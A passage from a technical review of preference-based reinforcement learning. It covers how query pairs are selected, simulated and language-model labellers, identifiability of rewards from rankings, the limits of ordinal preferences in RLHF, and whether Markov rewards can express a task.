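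On some of the 2017 tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement gave worse results than choosing them at random. Hu, Li and Zhan (2023), in *Query-policy Misalignment In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the comparisons that most improve the reward model overall need not improve the policy. For example, a walker that can already stand gains little from comparisons between ways of lying on the floor, even if the reward models disagree about them. Their method, QPA, therefore takes its pairs from the agent's recent behaviour.

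This has a drawback too, because an agent that only pursues its current reward produces clips that look more and more alike, and the person never sees the alternatives. Agnihotri and colleagues get more variety by *posterior sampling*. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and environment dynamics. Before each question, it draws two samples, computes the best policy for each, and shows one trajectory from each policy, so the person chooses between two plausible guesses at what they want. Their analysis of the algorithm assumes a finite set of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

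With neural networks, an ensemble usually stands in for this distribution. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, found that it does so badly. They gave each agent in a small group its own reward model from an ensemble, and the models became so similar that the group did about as well as QPA's single agent. PB² therefore rewards the agents for being different. One of its three agents, the anchor, maximises the learned reward and nothing else. A separate network looks at a state and guesses which agent was in it, and the other two agents earn a bonus for states that give them away:

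reward = learned reward + λ × ln(probability that the network assigns to the right agent)

They receive the bonus only while they earn at least 90% of the anchor's return, so they cannot stand out simply by failing. Whenever new answers change the reward model, PB² suspends the bonus until the agents have adapted. The program takes the clips for its questions from all three agents.

In a small navigation task, QPA and PB² started from the same four answers, and both learned to favour the wrong corner. After 20 answers, QPA's agent was still stuck there, while PB²'s had found a way to the goal. PB²'s average returns were not consistently better, however. In another navigation task, PB² averaged −211 after four comparisons and QPA averaged −406, but QPA was slightly ahead after ten. In a maze, PB² had the lowest average return of five methods after eight comparisons and the highest after twenty.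 Each average is over five runs, which varied widely.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tries to select pairs of clips that a person can tell apart. It first estimates how densely the positions of a robot's gripper cluster within each clip. The positions cluster tightly when the gripper hardly moves, so SENIOR uses this estimate to keep the 30% of pairs with the most movement. From these it selects pairs in which the gripper moves along different lines, using principal component analysis to find the main line of movement in each clip. (Such a line has no front or back, so the sign of the comparison is partly arbitrary.) SENIOR also guides exploration with a bonus that is high for positions that occur often in the compared clips and rarely in the agent's experience as a whole.

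The stronger of two versions of SENIOR succeeded 97% of the time on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or closing a window, compared with 53% to 70% for five earlier methods. On one task, locking a door, it came close to 100% with 250 comparisons, while the others needed 1,000 or more. Ni and colleagues then used a real arm to test policies trained in simulation. SENIOR's policy opened a door in 85% of 20 attempts, compared with 55% for the best of the other methods.

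### Learning from clips that nobody has compared

A reward model normally learns only from the compared clips, although the agent has stored thousands of others. Metcalf and colleagues use the rest to teach the model how the environment behaves. Their method, REED, first turns each state and action into a short list of numbers from which a simple network can predict the next state. It learns to do this from every step in the replay buffer, without human answers. A single linear layer, trained on the comparisons, then converts the list into a reward. Two movements that lead to similar outcomes get similar lists, so an answer about one also changes the reward for the other.

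With 50 comparisons, REED brought a simulated four-legged robot to 83% of the performance it reached with the true reward, and a two-legged walker to 66%. PEBBLE without REED reached 38% and 21%. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, reports that 50 comparisons with REED match the performance of 500 without it on three tasks. The 2022 results support this for the four-legged robot, where PEBBLE reached only 56% with 500 comparisons, but not for the walker, where REED reached 66% with 50 and PEBBLE 74% with 500, or for a running robot, where the figures were 70% and 86%. Adding REED to a different base algorithm improved performance less, and not at all on the running task.

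A model of the environment can also reduce the number of trial runs. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) use a model to simulate trajectories and generate varied questions from them, so a person can reject a risky movement without the robot having to carry it out.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, combine such a model with a preference for the unknown. Their agent imagines many short sequences of actions and scores each by

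Σ γ^t (reward + λ_r × uncertainty about the reward + λ_d × uncertainty about the dynamics) + γ^H (value + λ_q × uncertainty about the value)

where the sum runs over the H imagined steps and "value" is the return expected after them. Ensembles supply the estimates of uncertainty. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. For its questions, the program picks pairs with both a high predicted reward and a high uncertainty about it. Once the comparisons run out, a learned policy takes over from the planner.

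UBP2 succeeded 76% of the time, averaged over ten robot-arm tasks and the whole of training. Two methods without a model of the environment reached 61% and 62%, and a version of UBP2 that had a model but did not seek out uncertainty reached 63%, so nearly all the gain came from seeking out uncertainty. Replacing only the rule for choosing questions lowered the average to 69%. This average is higher for agents that learn in fewer environment steps, so the result mainly shows that UBP2 needed fewer trial runs, and it may not have needed fewer human answers.

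The table collects the main figures. "Program" stands for a simulated labeller, which answers from a known reward function in place of a person.

| Work | Task | Comparisons | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors, up to an hour | Nearly matched the true reward |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors, about five hours | Uneven |
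| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Backflips, one-legged robot | 900 | The researchers, under an hour | Repeated backflips |
| PEBBLE (2021) | Backflip, one-legged robot | 50 | The researchers | Learned the backflip |
| PEBBLE (2021) | Running and walking | 1,400 | Program | Matched the true reward |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Walking on four legs | 50 | Program | 83% of performance with the true reward |
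| Metcalf and colleagues | Pressing a button with a robot arm | 10,000 | Program | 65% of performance with the true reward |
| Ni and colleagues | Locking a door with a robot arm | 250 | Program | Almost always succeeded |
| Driss and colleagues | Finding the way through a maze | 20 | Program | Highest return of five methods |

The number of comparisons needed depends as much on the task as on the year of the study. It also depends on who answers. Every count below 700 comes from a program's answers, except for PEBBLE's 50 comparisons of backflips, which humans made.

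### Why a perfect labeller misleads

A simulated labeller usually adds up the true reward of each clip and prefers the higher total, even if the difference is one part in a thousand, which no person could see. It can also count things that do not show on a screen. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because people watching a video cannot see torques. A simulated labeller using the walker's full reward would count that penalty in every comparison.

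Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, called this kind of labeller unrealistic and built a benchmark with more fallible ones. They start from a variant of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)), with R = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

Here r_t is the true reward at step t of a clip H steps long. A very large β gives the perfect labeller, and a smaller one gives random mistakes that are most common when the clips' total rewards are close. If γ is below 1, the labeller is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of the clip. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last. Other settings make the labeller give the wrong answer with a fixed probability, decline to answer when neither clip is good enough, or call a tie when the totals are close. *B-Pref* measures how well a learning algorithm performs with each of these labellers.

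Such errors can change how the methods rank. With a perfect labeller, PB² and QPA did about equally well on walking and running tasks. Driss and colleagues then made the labeller answer at random whenever the returns of two clips differed by less than 10%. On the walker, PB² still scored about 750, while QPA fell to about 400 and PEBBLE to 350. Random answers have the same average effect on the loss as ties, but they do more harm when there are few comparisons, because the errors don't cancel out. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong on two tasks, success rates dropped sharply, both with SENIOR's way of choosing pairs and with QPA's. People can make considerably more errors than that, as the paid workers who judged T-REX's recordings did in some games.

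*B-Pref*'s labellers all apply the true reward, but imperfectly, and most of their errors would average out over enough comparisons. People may consistently judge by something other than the true reward. Agnihotri and colleagues allow for this in their model of rater competence, where the rater judges by their own estimate of the reward, which differs from the true one by a random amount. One parameter sets how large that difference is, and another sets how carefully the rater answers. An algorithm given the rater's competence learned better policies from the same previously collected comparisons.

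Experiments in 2017 compared human answers directly with a program's. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. In most of the Atari games, they worked as well as the same number of program answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest several causes for the weaker results, including mistakes, disagreement among contractors, and bursts of answers that all concerned the same stage of training.

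On two tasks, agents learned better from people's comparisons than from the program's. Contractors comparing clips of a four-legged robot were instructed to prefer those in which it stood upright, and this guided the agent more effectively than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright. In the driving game Enduro, contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, which helps an agent that explores at random and so rarely manages to overtake. In both cases, people judged the clips by a slightly different criterion from the reward function's, and it happened to be better for learning, but such differences may not help on other tasks.

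*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning? It's Complicated* compares the usual simulated labels with labels from a crowd of people on three tasks, in which a simulated body has to stand, walk or run.

### Rankings that no person gives

If human answers are scarce, another possible source of rankings is the order of events. In a recording of a successful attempt, a program can rank each moment above all the earlier ones, on the assumption that the agent was getting closer to its goal throughout. T-REX uses a mild form of this idea when it does not compare an early piece of a good game with a late piece of a bad one. A ranking by time agrees with a person's ranking only to the extent that progress is steady. It suits a task such as closing a drawer, where progress is visible. It doesn't help with walking at a steady pace, since the last stride is no better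 than the first, and it goes wrong when a task requires a detour. For example, a robot that has to put down a cup before it can open a cupboard would seem to move away from its goal and back again.

Comparisons can also come from a language model, or from a vision-language model such as the one that ranked still frames for Katkuri and colleagues. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to train a simulated four-legged robot to run at a given speed. The language model reads the robot's state, not video, at evenly spaced moments of two trajectories and judges which is better in three respects: how closely the robot keeps to the commanded velocity, how stable its body is, and how smoothly it moves. Each respect has its own prompt, and the program runs each prompt several times and takes the majority answer.

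A reward model with three outputs learns from these answers through the Bradley–Terry formula, and a weighted sum of the outputs gives every state a score. The agent's reward is the change in this score from one step to the next. Over an infinite run with discounting, these changes add up to (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the scores, minus a constant that depends only on the starting state. The best policy is therefore the same as if the agent received the scores directly, but in the experiments the agent learned much faster and performed better in the end when it was rewarded for the changes. On flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles, MAPL's policies trained with 500 compared pairs followed the commanded velocity at least as well as policies trained with an expert's ten-part reward function.

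Chen and colleagues also checked GPT-5-mini's answers on 100 pairs of trajectories. When the model gave one overall judgement, it agreed with the expert's reward function 63% of the time. With separate prompts, it agreed with the corresponding part of that function 88% of the time on velocity, 76% on stability and 98% on smoothness. A single prompt asking for all three rankings reached only 67% on velocity, so most of the improvement there came from the separate prompts and the repeated questions. The overall judgement may be better than 63% suggests, because matching the expert overall also requires guessing how much weight the expert gave each part, and a sensible person could weigh them differently.

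MAPL leaves that weighing to the researchers, who set the three weights by hand and gave smoothness two and a half times as much weight on stairs and obstacles as on easier ground. They report that the exact values matter little as long as the more important criteria get the larger weights. Still, their claim to have eliminated reward engineering for each terrain is a little too strong.

These percentages measure agreement with a formula, and Chen and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same trajectories. Agreement with the formula is fairly weak evidence of agreement with people. If a language model and a person each match the formula on 80% of pairs, they could agree with each other on anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how many mistakes they share. On smoothness, a person watching a video might well do worse than the language model, because the formula measures small changes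 in the motor commands, which the language model can read as numbers but the person cannot see.

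## How much of an objective does a ranking determine?

Even if people could answer every possible comparison as often as needed, and their answers followed the assumed model exactly, several reward functions might still fit all the answers. Statisticians call this an *identifiability* problem. It is harmless if these reward functions all lead to the same best policy, which is all that Wirth and colleagues ask of a learned reward.

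### When the data are good enough

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this idea into a precise test. They treat the source of the data as a function f. It takes a reward function R and returns the answers people would give if R were what they wanted. The intended use is another function g, for example one that takes R and returns its optimal policies. The data are good enough for that use if, for any two rewards R₁ and R₂,

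f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Rankings are sufficient for a given use if any two reward functions that produce the same rankings also produce the same result for that use. The same rankings can be sufficient for one use but not another. For example, they may determine which policy is best but leave it unclear what the person values.

The results below hold for environments with finitely many states and actions, a known discount factor γ below 1, and rewards R(s, a, s′) that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. They also assume that people judge trajectories by the sum of these rewards, although rewards of this kind cannot express some objectives.

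### What each kind of comparison leaves open

Comparisons of segments do best. If people compare segments of any length and make mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, their answers fix the reward of every transition that can occur. The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, whose return is 0. If people prefer the step with probability P, then

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P))

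where β measures how reliably people pick the higher return. With β = 1, a step that people choose 73% of the time has a reward of 1. Only impossible transitions remain open, because no clip can contain them.

In real experiments, rankings determine neither the scale of the reward nor whether every step carries a constant bonus. The scale is undetermined because β is unknown, and doubling every reward while halving β gives the same answers. The bonus is undetermined because experimenters show clips of equal length and never an empty one, as in the 2017 experiments.

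Comparisons of whole trajectories leave more open, namely *potential shaping*. This attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential has to be 0 in states where the episode ends.

A robot walks from its start S to a doorway D and then to a goal G, where the episode ends. The true reward is 0 for the first step and 1 for the second, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the doorway has a potential of 1 and the other two states have a potential of 0, the rewards become 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 for the first step and 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 for the second, and the return is still 0.9. With a potential of 2 at the doorway, the rewards become 1.8 and −1, and the return is again 0.9.

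These three reward functions seem to describe different goals, but they all lead to the same behaviour. The first rewards reaching G, the second rewards reaching the doorway, and the third penalizes arriving at G. The robot can't exploit the reward at the doorway by walking back and forth, because with a potential of 1, stepping back from D to S gives −1 and returning to D gives only 0.9.

The intermediate potentials cancel, so over n steps from s₀ to sₙ, shaping changes the return by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Over a whole trajectory the first term vanishes, which leaves −Φ(s₀). If all starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same amount, so comparisons of whole trajectories don't change. Every policy's expected return also shifts by that amount, so the best policy stays the best. Comparisons of segments can change, however. Under the true reward, a clip of the robot walking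 from D to G has a return of 1, and a clip of it walking from S to D has a return of 0. With a potential of 1 at the doorway, the returns become 0 and 0.9, which reverses their order.

The table lists what remains open with unlimited data. A transition is unreachable if no trajectory from a starting state can contain it.

| What people compare | What their answers leave open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
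|---|---|---|
| Segments, with Bradley–Terry mistakes | Impossible transitions | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, with Bradley–Terry mistakes | Unreachable transitions, potential shaping | Yes |
| Segments, without mistakes | Impossible transitions, scale, and in some environments any change that keeps the rewards in order and zero at zero | Not always |
| Whole trajectories, without mistakes | At least unreachable transitions, potential shaping and scale | Not always |

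People who sometimes make mistakes when ranking trajectories provide more information about the objective than people who never do. Error-free answers show only which of two returns is higher. Skalse and colleagues explain that under the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of mistakes depends on the difference between the two returns, so it also shows how large that difference is.

### When order is not enough

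Suppose a robot comes to a ditch. It can take the long way round over a bridge, which is certain to get it across, or it can jump, with an equal chance of making it across or falling in. A person ranks a successful jump (A) above taking the bridge (B), and taking the bridge above falling in (C).

If the person's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0, the jump is worth 0.5 on average and the bridge 0.8, so the robot should take the bridge. If they are 1, 0.2 and 0, the jump is still worth 0.5 but the bridge only 0.2, so the robot should jump. Both sets of utilities give the same ranking but different best actions, so repeating the ranking will not show which action is better. If the robot could be sure of clearing the ditch, the ranking would be enough, because it could choose A.

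Comparing longer trajectories can sometimes reveal the strength of a preference. Suppose there are two ditches, and the person compares a run in which the robot takes the bridge both times with a run in which it clears one ditch and falls into the other. Ignoring discounting, the returns are 1.6 and 1 with the first set of utilities, and 0.4 and 1 with the second, so a single error-free answer distinguishes the two sets. Skalse and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that in some environments a perfect ranking of segments determines everything about the reward function except its scale. Their example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the higher-reward action once is then worth the same as taking the other twice, and only a change of scale preserves this tie. In another of their environments, only the first step can have a nonzero reward, so rewards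 never add up across steps and the ranking doesn't determine the strength of preference.

Chatbot training usually compares single answers to a single prompt, so it cannot use sums in this way. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider two language models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The other has slightly better spelling and style on the remaining two, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm given only which answer people prefer can always pick the best available model, however much data it has. The theorem requires the algorithm to succeed for every possible preference and every set of available models, so it does not show how often an algorithm would pick the wrong model. They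 also show that training makes trade-offs between prompts. In one run of direct preference optimisation, 27 of 100 sampled prompts ended with a higher loss than they had before training.

### How much can order alone cost?

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how bad the result of training on preference data can be. They describe a pretrained language model as a fixed set of m strategies for answering queries, and further training as learning which strategy to use for each query. The model can't distinguish every query from every other, so it has to use one strategy for many of them. The problem therefore resembles an election, with queries as voters and strategies as candidates.

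A walker that can't tell what it is standing on has the same problem. It has three gaits, and a person values them as follows:

| Ground | Sprint | Steady walk | Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sand | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ice | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.7 | 1 |

The steady walk is best overall but never comes first. Under the *Borda count*, which here gives each gait 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, sprinting gets 4 points, the steady walk 3 and crawling 2. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is equivalent to this count. A different count would not solve the problem, because the rankings would be the same if the steady walk were worth 0.1 on each surface instead of 0.9, and sprinting would then be best. The ditch example has the same problem, with chance in place of the unseen ground.

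The main theorem in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* is that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some utility function for which the best model that training could have produced is better than the one it does produce, by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This holds even if the algorithm can request unlimited, perfect comparisons during training.

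This is a worst case, and its assumptions fit some agents poorly. It requires far more possible queries than the model can distinguish. If the walker could see the ice, the rankings alone would be enough to teach it to sprint on grass and crawl on ice. The theorem also assumes a fixed menu of strategies, which an agent trained from scratch doesn't have. And its comparisons are between single answers to the same query, so nobody ever compares two mediocre results with a good one and a bad one, as in the case of the two ditches. The basic problem is that a good compromise can lose every vote for first place, and this requires only that the agent cannot tell some situations apart. But the √m result would need a separate proof for trajectory rankings.

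Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment with 50 reasoning questions. For each, they paired two correct answers, one in which the model went back to check or correct itself and one in which it did not. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that rankings discourage a habit that makes models more reliable. That is plausible, but both answers in every pair were correct, and checking and correcting are most useful when the direct answer would have been wrong. The experiment also used only one artificial rater and did not train a model on its preferences, so it does not show how much harm they would do.

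### Reading strength from inconsistent answers

The Bradley–Terry model seems to avoid this problem, because it infers the strength of a preference from how often people contradict themselves. With utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 in the ditch example, people choose A over B 55% of the time and B over C 69% of the time. With utilities of 1, 0.2 and 0, the two percentages swap. People choose A over C 73% of the time in both cases. With enough answers, we can therefore tell from the percentages whether the robot should jump.

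Telling a 55% preference rate from a 69% one correctly in 95% of cases takes about 130 judgements of the same pair. As Whitfill and Slocum note, real datasets usually contain one judgement per pair, so the reward model has to estimate the preference rate from similar pairs.

More data cannot help if the consistency of people's choices depends on something other than the difference in value. If a careful person always picks A over B and B over C, both percentages are 100% whichever set of utilities is right. The predicted differences can then keep growing, and where they stop depends on the network and the length of training. Clips can also be hard to compare for reasons unrelated to their value. For example, people may disagree about which of two walks puts more strain on a knee joint because the strain is hard to see, even though it matters a great deal. Whitfill and Slocum point out that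 people will almost always reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and will reject dangerous medical advice just as reliably. Bradley–Terry therefore assigns the same importance to both.

Even when the noise does depend on utility, the designer has to know how. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which people choose the first answer with probability u₁ / (u₁ + u₂), without the exponentials. Utilities of 2 and 1 give 67% under this formula, and so do utilities of 200 and 100. The answers therefore cannot show which queries matter most. In their setting the possible loss is now a factor that grows in proportion to m, more than in the theorem for perfect answers. (The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first theorem also holds when the utilities of all the strategies add up to 1 for every query, and the second does not.)

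### Getting at the strength directly

One remedy is to have people compare *lotteries*, sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Given a choice between B for certain and an equal chance of A or C, a person with the first set of utilities takes B and a person with the second takes the gamble. Varying the odds narrows the estimate further, because the chance of A at which the person is indifferent equals the utility of B on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping, scale and unreachable transitions, none of which affects the best policy in the same environment. In practice, someone would have to watch several runs from each of two policies and judge the mixtures, which is much more work than comparing two clips.

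Another remedy is to ask people how strong their preference is. Whitfill and Slocum gave labellers a fixed imaginary budget and asked what they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. They then trained a reward model so that the difference between the two answers' rewards matched the price. With enough data, this method selects the best model if each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller. Five labellers supplied more than 25,000 judgements and reported that naming a price took about 6–10% longer than choosing. On pairs kept out of training, a model trained on the prices predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. That comparison favours the first model, because it was trained to predict prices. Models trained this way also scored higher on preference benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which is better evidence for the method.

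A modest number of numerical ratings may be enough. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem on ordinary elections showing that, for any number of candidates m, the loss stays within a constant factor if the number of ratings grows only with (log m)². Whether people could assign a numerical value to a robot's walk as easily as to a chatbot's answer remains to be tested.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer the strength of a preference from information that comes with the answer, such as response time, since people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. But some people are generally faster than others, so it compares response times only within a group of similar cases, such as the answers of one person. Within each group, it sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial last item with a score of 0. It then applies the Plackett–Luce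 model to this list, which ranks comparisons instead of clips. The score of each comparison is the predicted utility of the winner minus that of the loser.

In the ditch example, suppose that the person picks B over C quickly and A over B slowly. The list is then "B over C", "A over B", 0. With utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, the first two scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and the probability of this order is

e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.2 + 1) × e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 1) = 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.28

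With utilities of 1, 0.2 and 0, the scores swap and the probability is 0.27 × 0.69 = 0.19. Training therefore favours the first set, under which the robot should take the bridge, although the choices alone could not distinguish the two sets. Placing the 0 last pushes every winner's utility above the loser's. For a group with only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with simulated response times. They measured the correlation between the predicted and true sizes of the utility differences between items. With 50 training comparisons and error-free choices, ResponseRank reached 0.67. Plain Bradley–Terry reached 0.53, even though error-free choices contain no direct information about preference strength. A network biased toward smooth functions and trained on many overlapping comparisons will often estimate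 the differences fairly well. This makes the impossibility results less alarming in practice, but the estimates are still guesses, and more data of the same kind cannot correct them if they are wrong.

Response time failed as a signal on real judgements of chatbot answers. The reward model that used it scored 47.2% on a separate benchmark, compared with 52.6% for Bradley–Terry and 47.7% for a version of ResponseRank that sorted the comparisons at random. The labellers also wrote justifications and filled in other ratings, which probably obscured how long they took to decide. When labellers said whether their preference was slight or clear, the score rose to 53.2%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Agreement among four labellers worked best, at 55.6%, but it requires four judgements of every pair.

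The control experiments used three simulated robots, including the walker, and a driving task in which a car merges onto a motorway. A program answered 5,000 comparisons of segments up to 50 steps long and also gave the exact difference in return as the measure of strength, which no person could do. The experimenters ran each task at four levels of noise in the rewards. ResponseRank's policies had the higher average final return in 12 of the 16 cases, including all four in the driving task, where the gain was small. On the walker, ResponseRank did worse at three of the four noise levels. Each average came from only five runs, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlapped or touched in every case. Kaufmann and colleagues call these experiments small in scale. The simulated robots' movements also involve little chance, so the experiments hardly test the choice between a risky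 and a safe action that motivates the method.

### Moving the reward to another environment

People often compare clips from a simulator and then use the learned reward on a real robot, where the same action can have different results. Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are, as long as the discount factor stays the same. But other ambiguities in the reward that made no difference in the simulator may matter on the robot.

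Suppose the jump over the ditch succeeds half the time in the simulator, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.5, and it would also be 0.5 if success earned 10 and failure −9. If the real robot succeeds 60% of the time, the first reward averages 0.6 and the second 2.4. Rewards of 498 and −497 also average 0.5 in the simulator, but they average 100 on the real robot. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible next states, s′, without changing the action's expected reward in the simulator.

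Their transfer theorem shows that this works for any set of target numbers, one for each action in each state. Some reward function keeps the original averages in the first environment and has exactly the target numbers as its averages in the second, wherever the transition probabilities differ. A difference as small as 50% against 51% is enough. If the data depend only on averages in the first environment, they don't constrain what the learned reward favours in those parts of the second.

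Data of this kind include demonstrations, because an expert chooses an action before knowing how it will turn out. They also include action preferences, if people judge each action by its expected return. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a very wide range of data sources is too ambiguous to guarantee transfer, but their results show an exception for comparisons of trajectories with Bradley–Terry mistakes. A person who compares clips sees whether the jump succeeded. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, they prefer the successful jump 73% of the time. If the rewards are 10 and −9, they prefer it practically always, so their answers distinguish the two reward functions. Using a reward function that takes only the state and the action also rules out redistribution, because the reward cannot depend on the next state.

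If the simulator's floor is never slippery, no clip shows the robot slipping, and trajectory rankings can't show how bad slipping is. Even perfect rankings also leave out strength of preference, which may not matter until the robot leaves the simulator. If every jump succeeds there, the robot learns to jump with either set of utilities. Once real jumps start to fail, the right choice depends on whether the bridge is worth 0.8 or 0.2. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. For this robot, that would mean showing people clips from simulators with slippery floors and jumps that sometimes fail.

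## Which objectives can the learned reward not express?

Unlimited comparisons help only if some reward function fits them. A reward model scores a trajectory by adding up a reward for each step, and a *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A person ranking whole trajectories can also consider how the steps relate to each other, which a sum of Markov rewards may be unable to represent.

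### Two choices that depend on each other

Suppose a robot packs a lunch box with two compartments and puts either an apple or a sandwich in each. Its state records which compartment it is filling, but not what is already in the box. A person wants one of each, so they rank "apple, sandwich" and "sandwich, apple" above "apple, apple" and "sandwich, sandwich".

Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for filling the first and second compartments, with any discount already included in r₂. A reward function that produces this ranking must satisfy

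r₁(apple) + r₂(sandwich) > r₁(apple) + r₂(apple)

r₁(sandwich) + r₂(apple) > r₁(sandwich) + r₂(sandwich)

After the r₁ terms cancel, the upper line requires a higher reward for a sandwich than for an apple in the second compartment, and the lower line requires the opposite. No rewards satisfy both, whatever the discount factor.

If a person compares each good box with each bad box equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives apples and sandwiches the same reward. It predicts 50% for every comparison, even though the person's answers never vary. Nobody could tell from the fitted model alone whether the person answered consistently or at random.

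The problem disappears if the state also records what is in the first compartment. The robot can then earn 1 for adding the missing item and 0 for adding a duplicate. This takes three states instead of two, but the number of states grows quickly as choices are added. With ten compartments, remembering every earlier choice takes 1,023 states, compared with 10 without memory. If only the number of apples matters, 55 states are enough, so it helps to know which part of the past the person cares about.

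A Markov reward can still get the robot to pack a good box. If an apple earns 1 in the first compartment and a sandwich earns 1 in the second, the robot will pack one of each. But "sandwich, apple" has the lowest return, although the person likes it just as much. If someone has already put a sandwich in the first compartment, the robot will add a second sandwich.

The walker has a similar problem if the person wants it to alternate its feet. Whether it should land on the left foot depends on which foot landed last, and the 17 numbers that describe its current state do not include that. The position of the other leg gives a clue, so a Markov reward may come close to expressing this preference.

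### How common are such tasks?

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. Both kinds of ordering may leave some pairs unranked. A reward function expresses an ordering if the returns follow it. It expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same expected return and every other policy has a lower one.

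"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves, for each of its definitions of a task, that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that expresses it. The proof uses a pair of choices like those in the lunch box. In another example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies do this, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes exactly those four the best.

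The requirement that all acceptable policies be equally good rules out some fairly ordinary tasks. Suppose a lunch box has two slots, each holding an apple or a sandwich, and every box is acceptable except the one with two sandwiches. If the three acceptable boxes have equal returns, the box with two sandwiches must have the same return. But if the acceptable boxes only need higher returns than the unacceptable one, a reward of 1 for each apple is enough. Abel and colleagues also study this looser requirement, under which rewards can express more tasks.

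They give a method for checking whether a suitable reward exists. A trajectory's return is a sum of unknown rewards, each multiplied by a known discount, so every judgement in the ranking becomes a linear inequality:

return of the better trajectory − return of the worse one ≥ ε

*Linear programming*, a standard way to optimise under linear constraints, finds the rewards within fixed limits that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards express the ranking. Otherwise, no Markov reward expresses it. In the lunch box example, adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε cannot be positive. For orderings of policies, the method uses the expected discounted number of times each policy takes each action in each state.

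Checking whether a suitable reward exists is efficient for environments with finitely many states and actions, provided the rewards can be any numbers. When one exists, the method also finds it. Abel and colleagues tried this on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. They built a reward for two very cautious policies, and an agent trained on it quickly learned to act like one of them. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

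To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and checked whether a Markov reward could express each one. The environments typically had four states and three actions, which allows 81 policies, and most sets contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the sets grew larger and their policies became less alike.

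Abel and colleagues' conclusion that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived special cases holds for random tasks, but people do not choose tasks at random. The behaviours a person finds acceptable often share a purpose, which two policies drawn at random from 81 usually lack. The experiment therefore cannot show how often a real ranking would fail the check.

### Several aims, caution and keeping options open

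*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies kinds of tasks that people ask for in practice, and defines a task as a complete ordering of policies.

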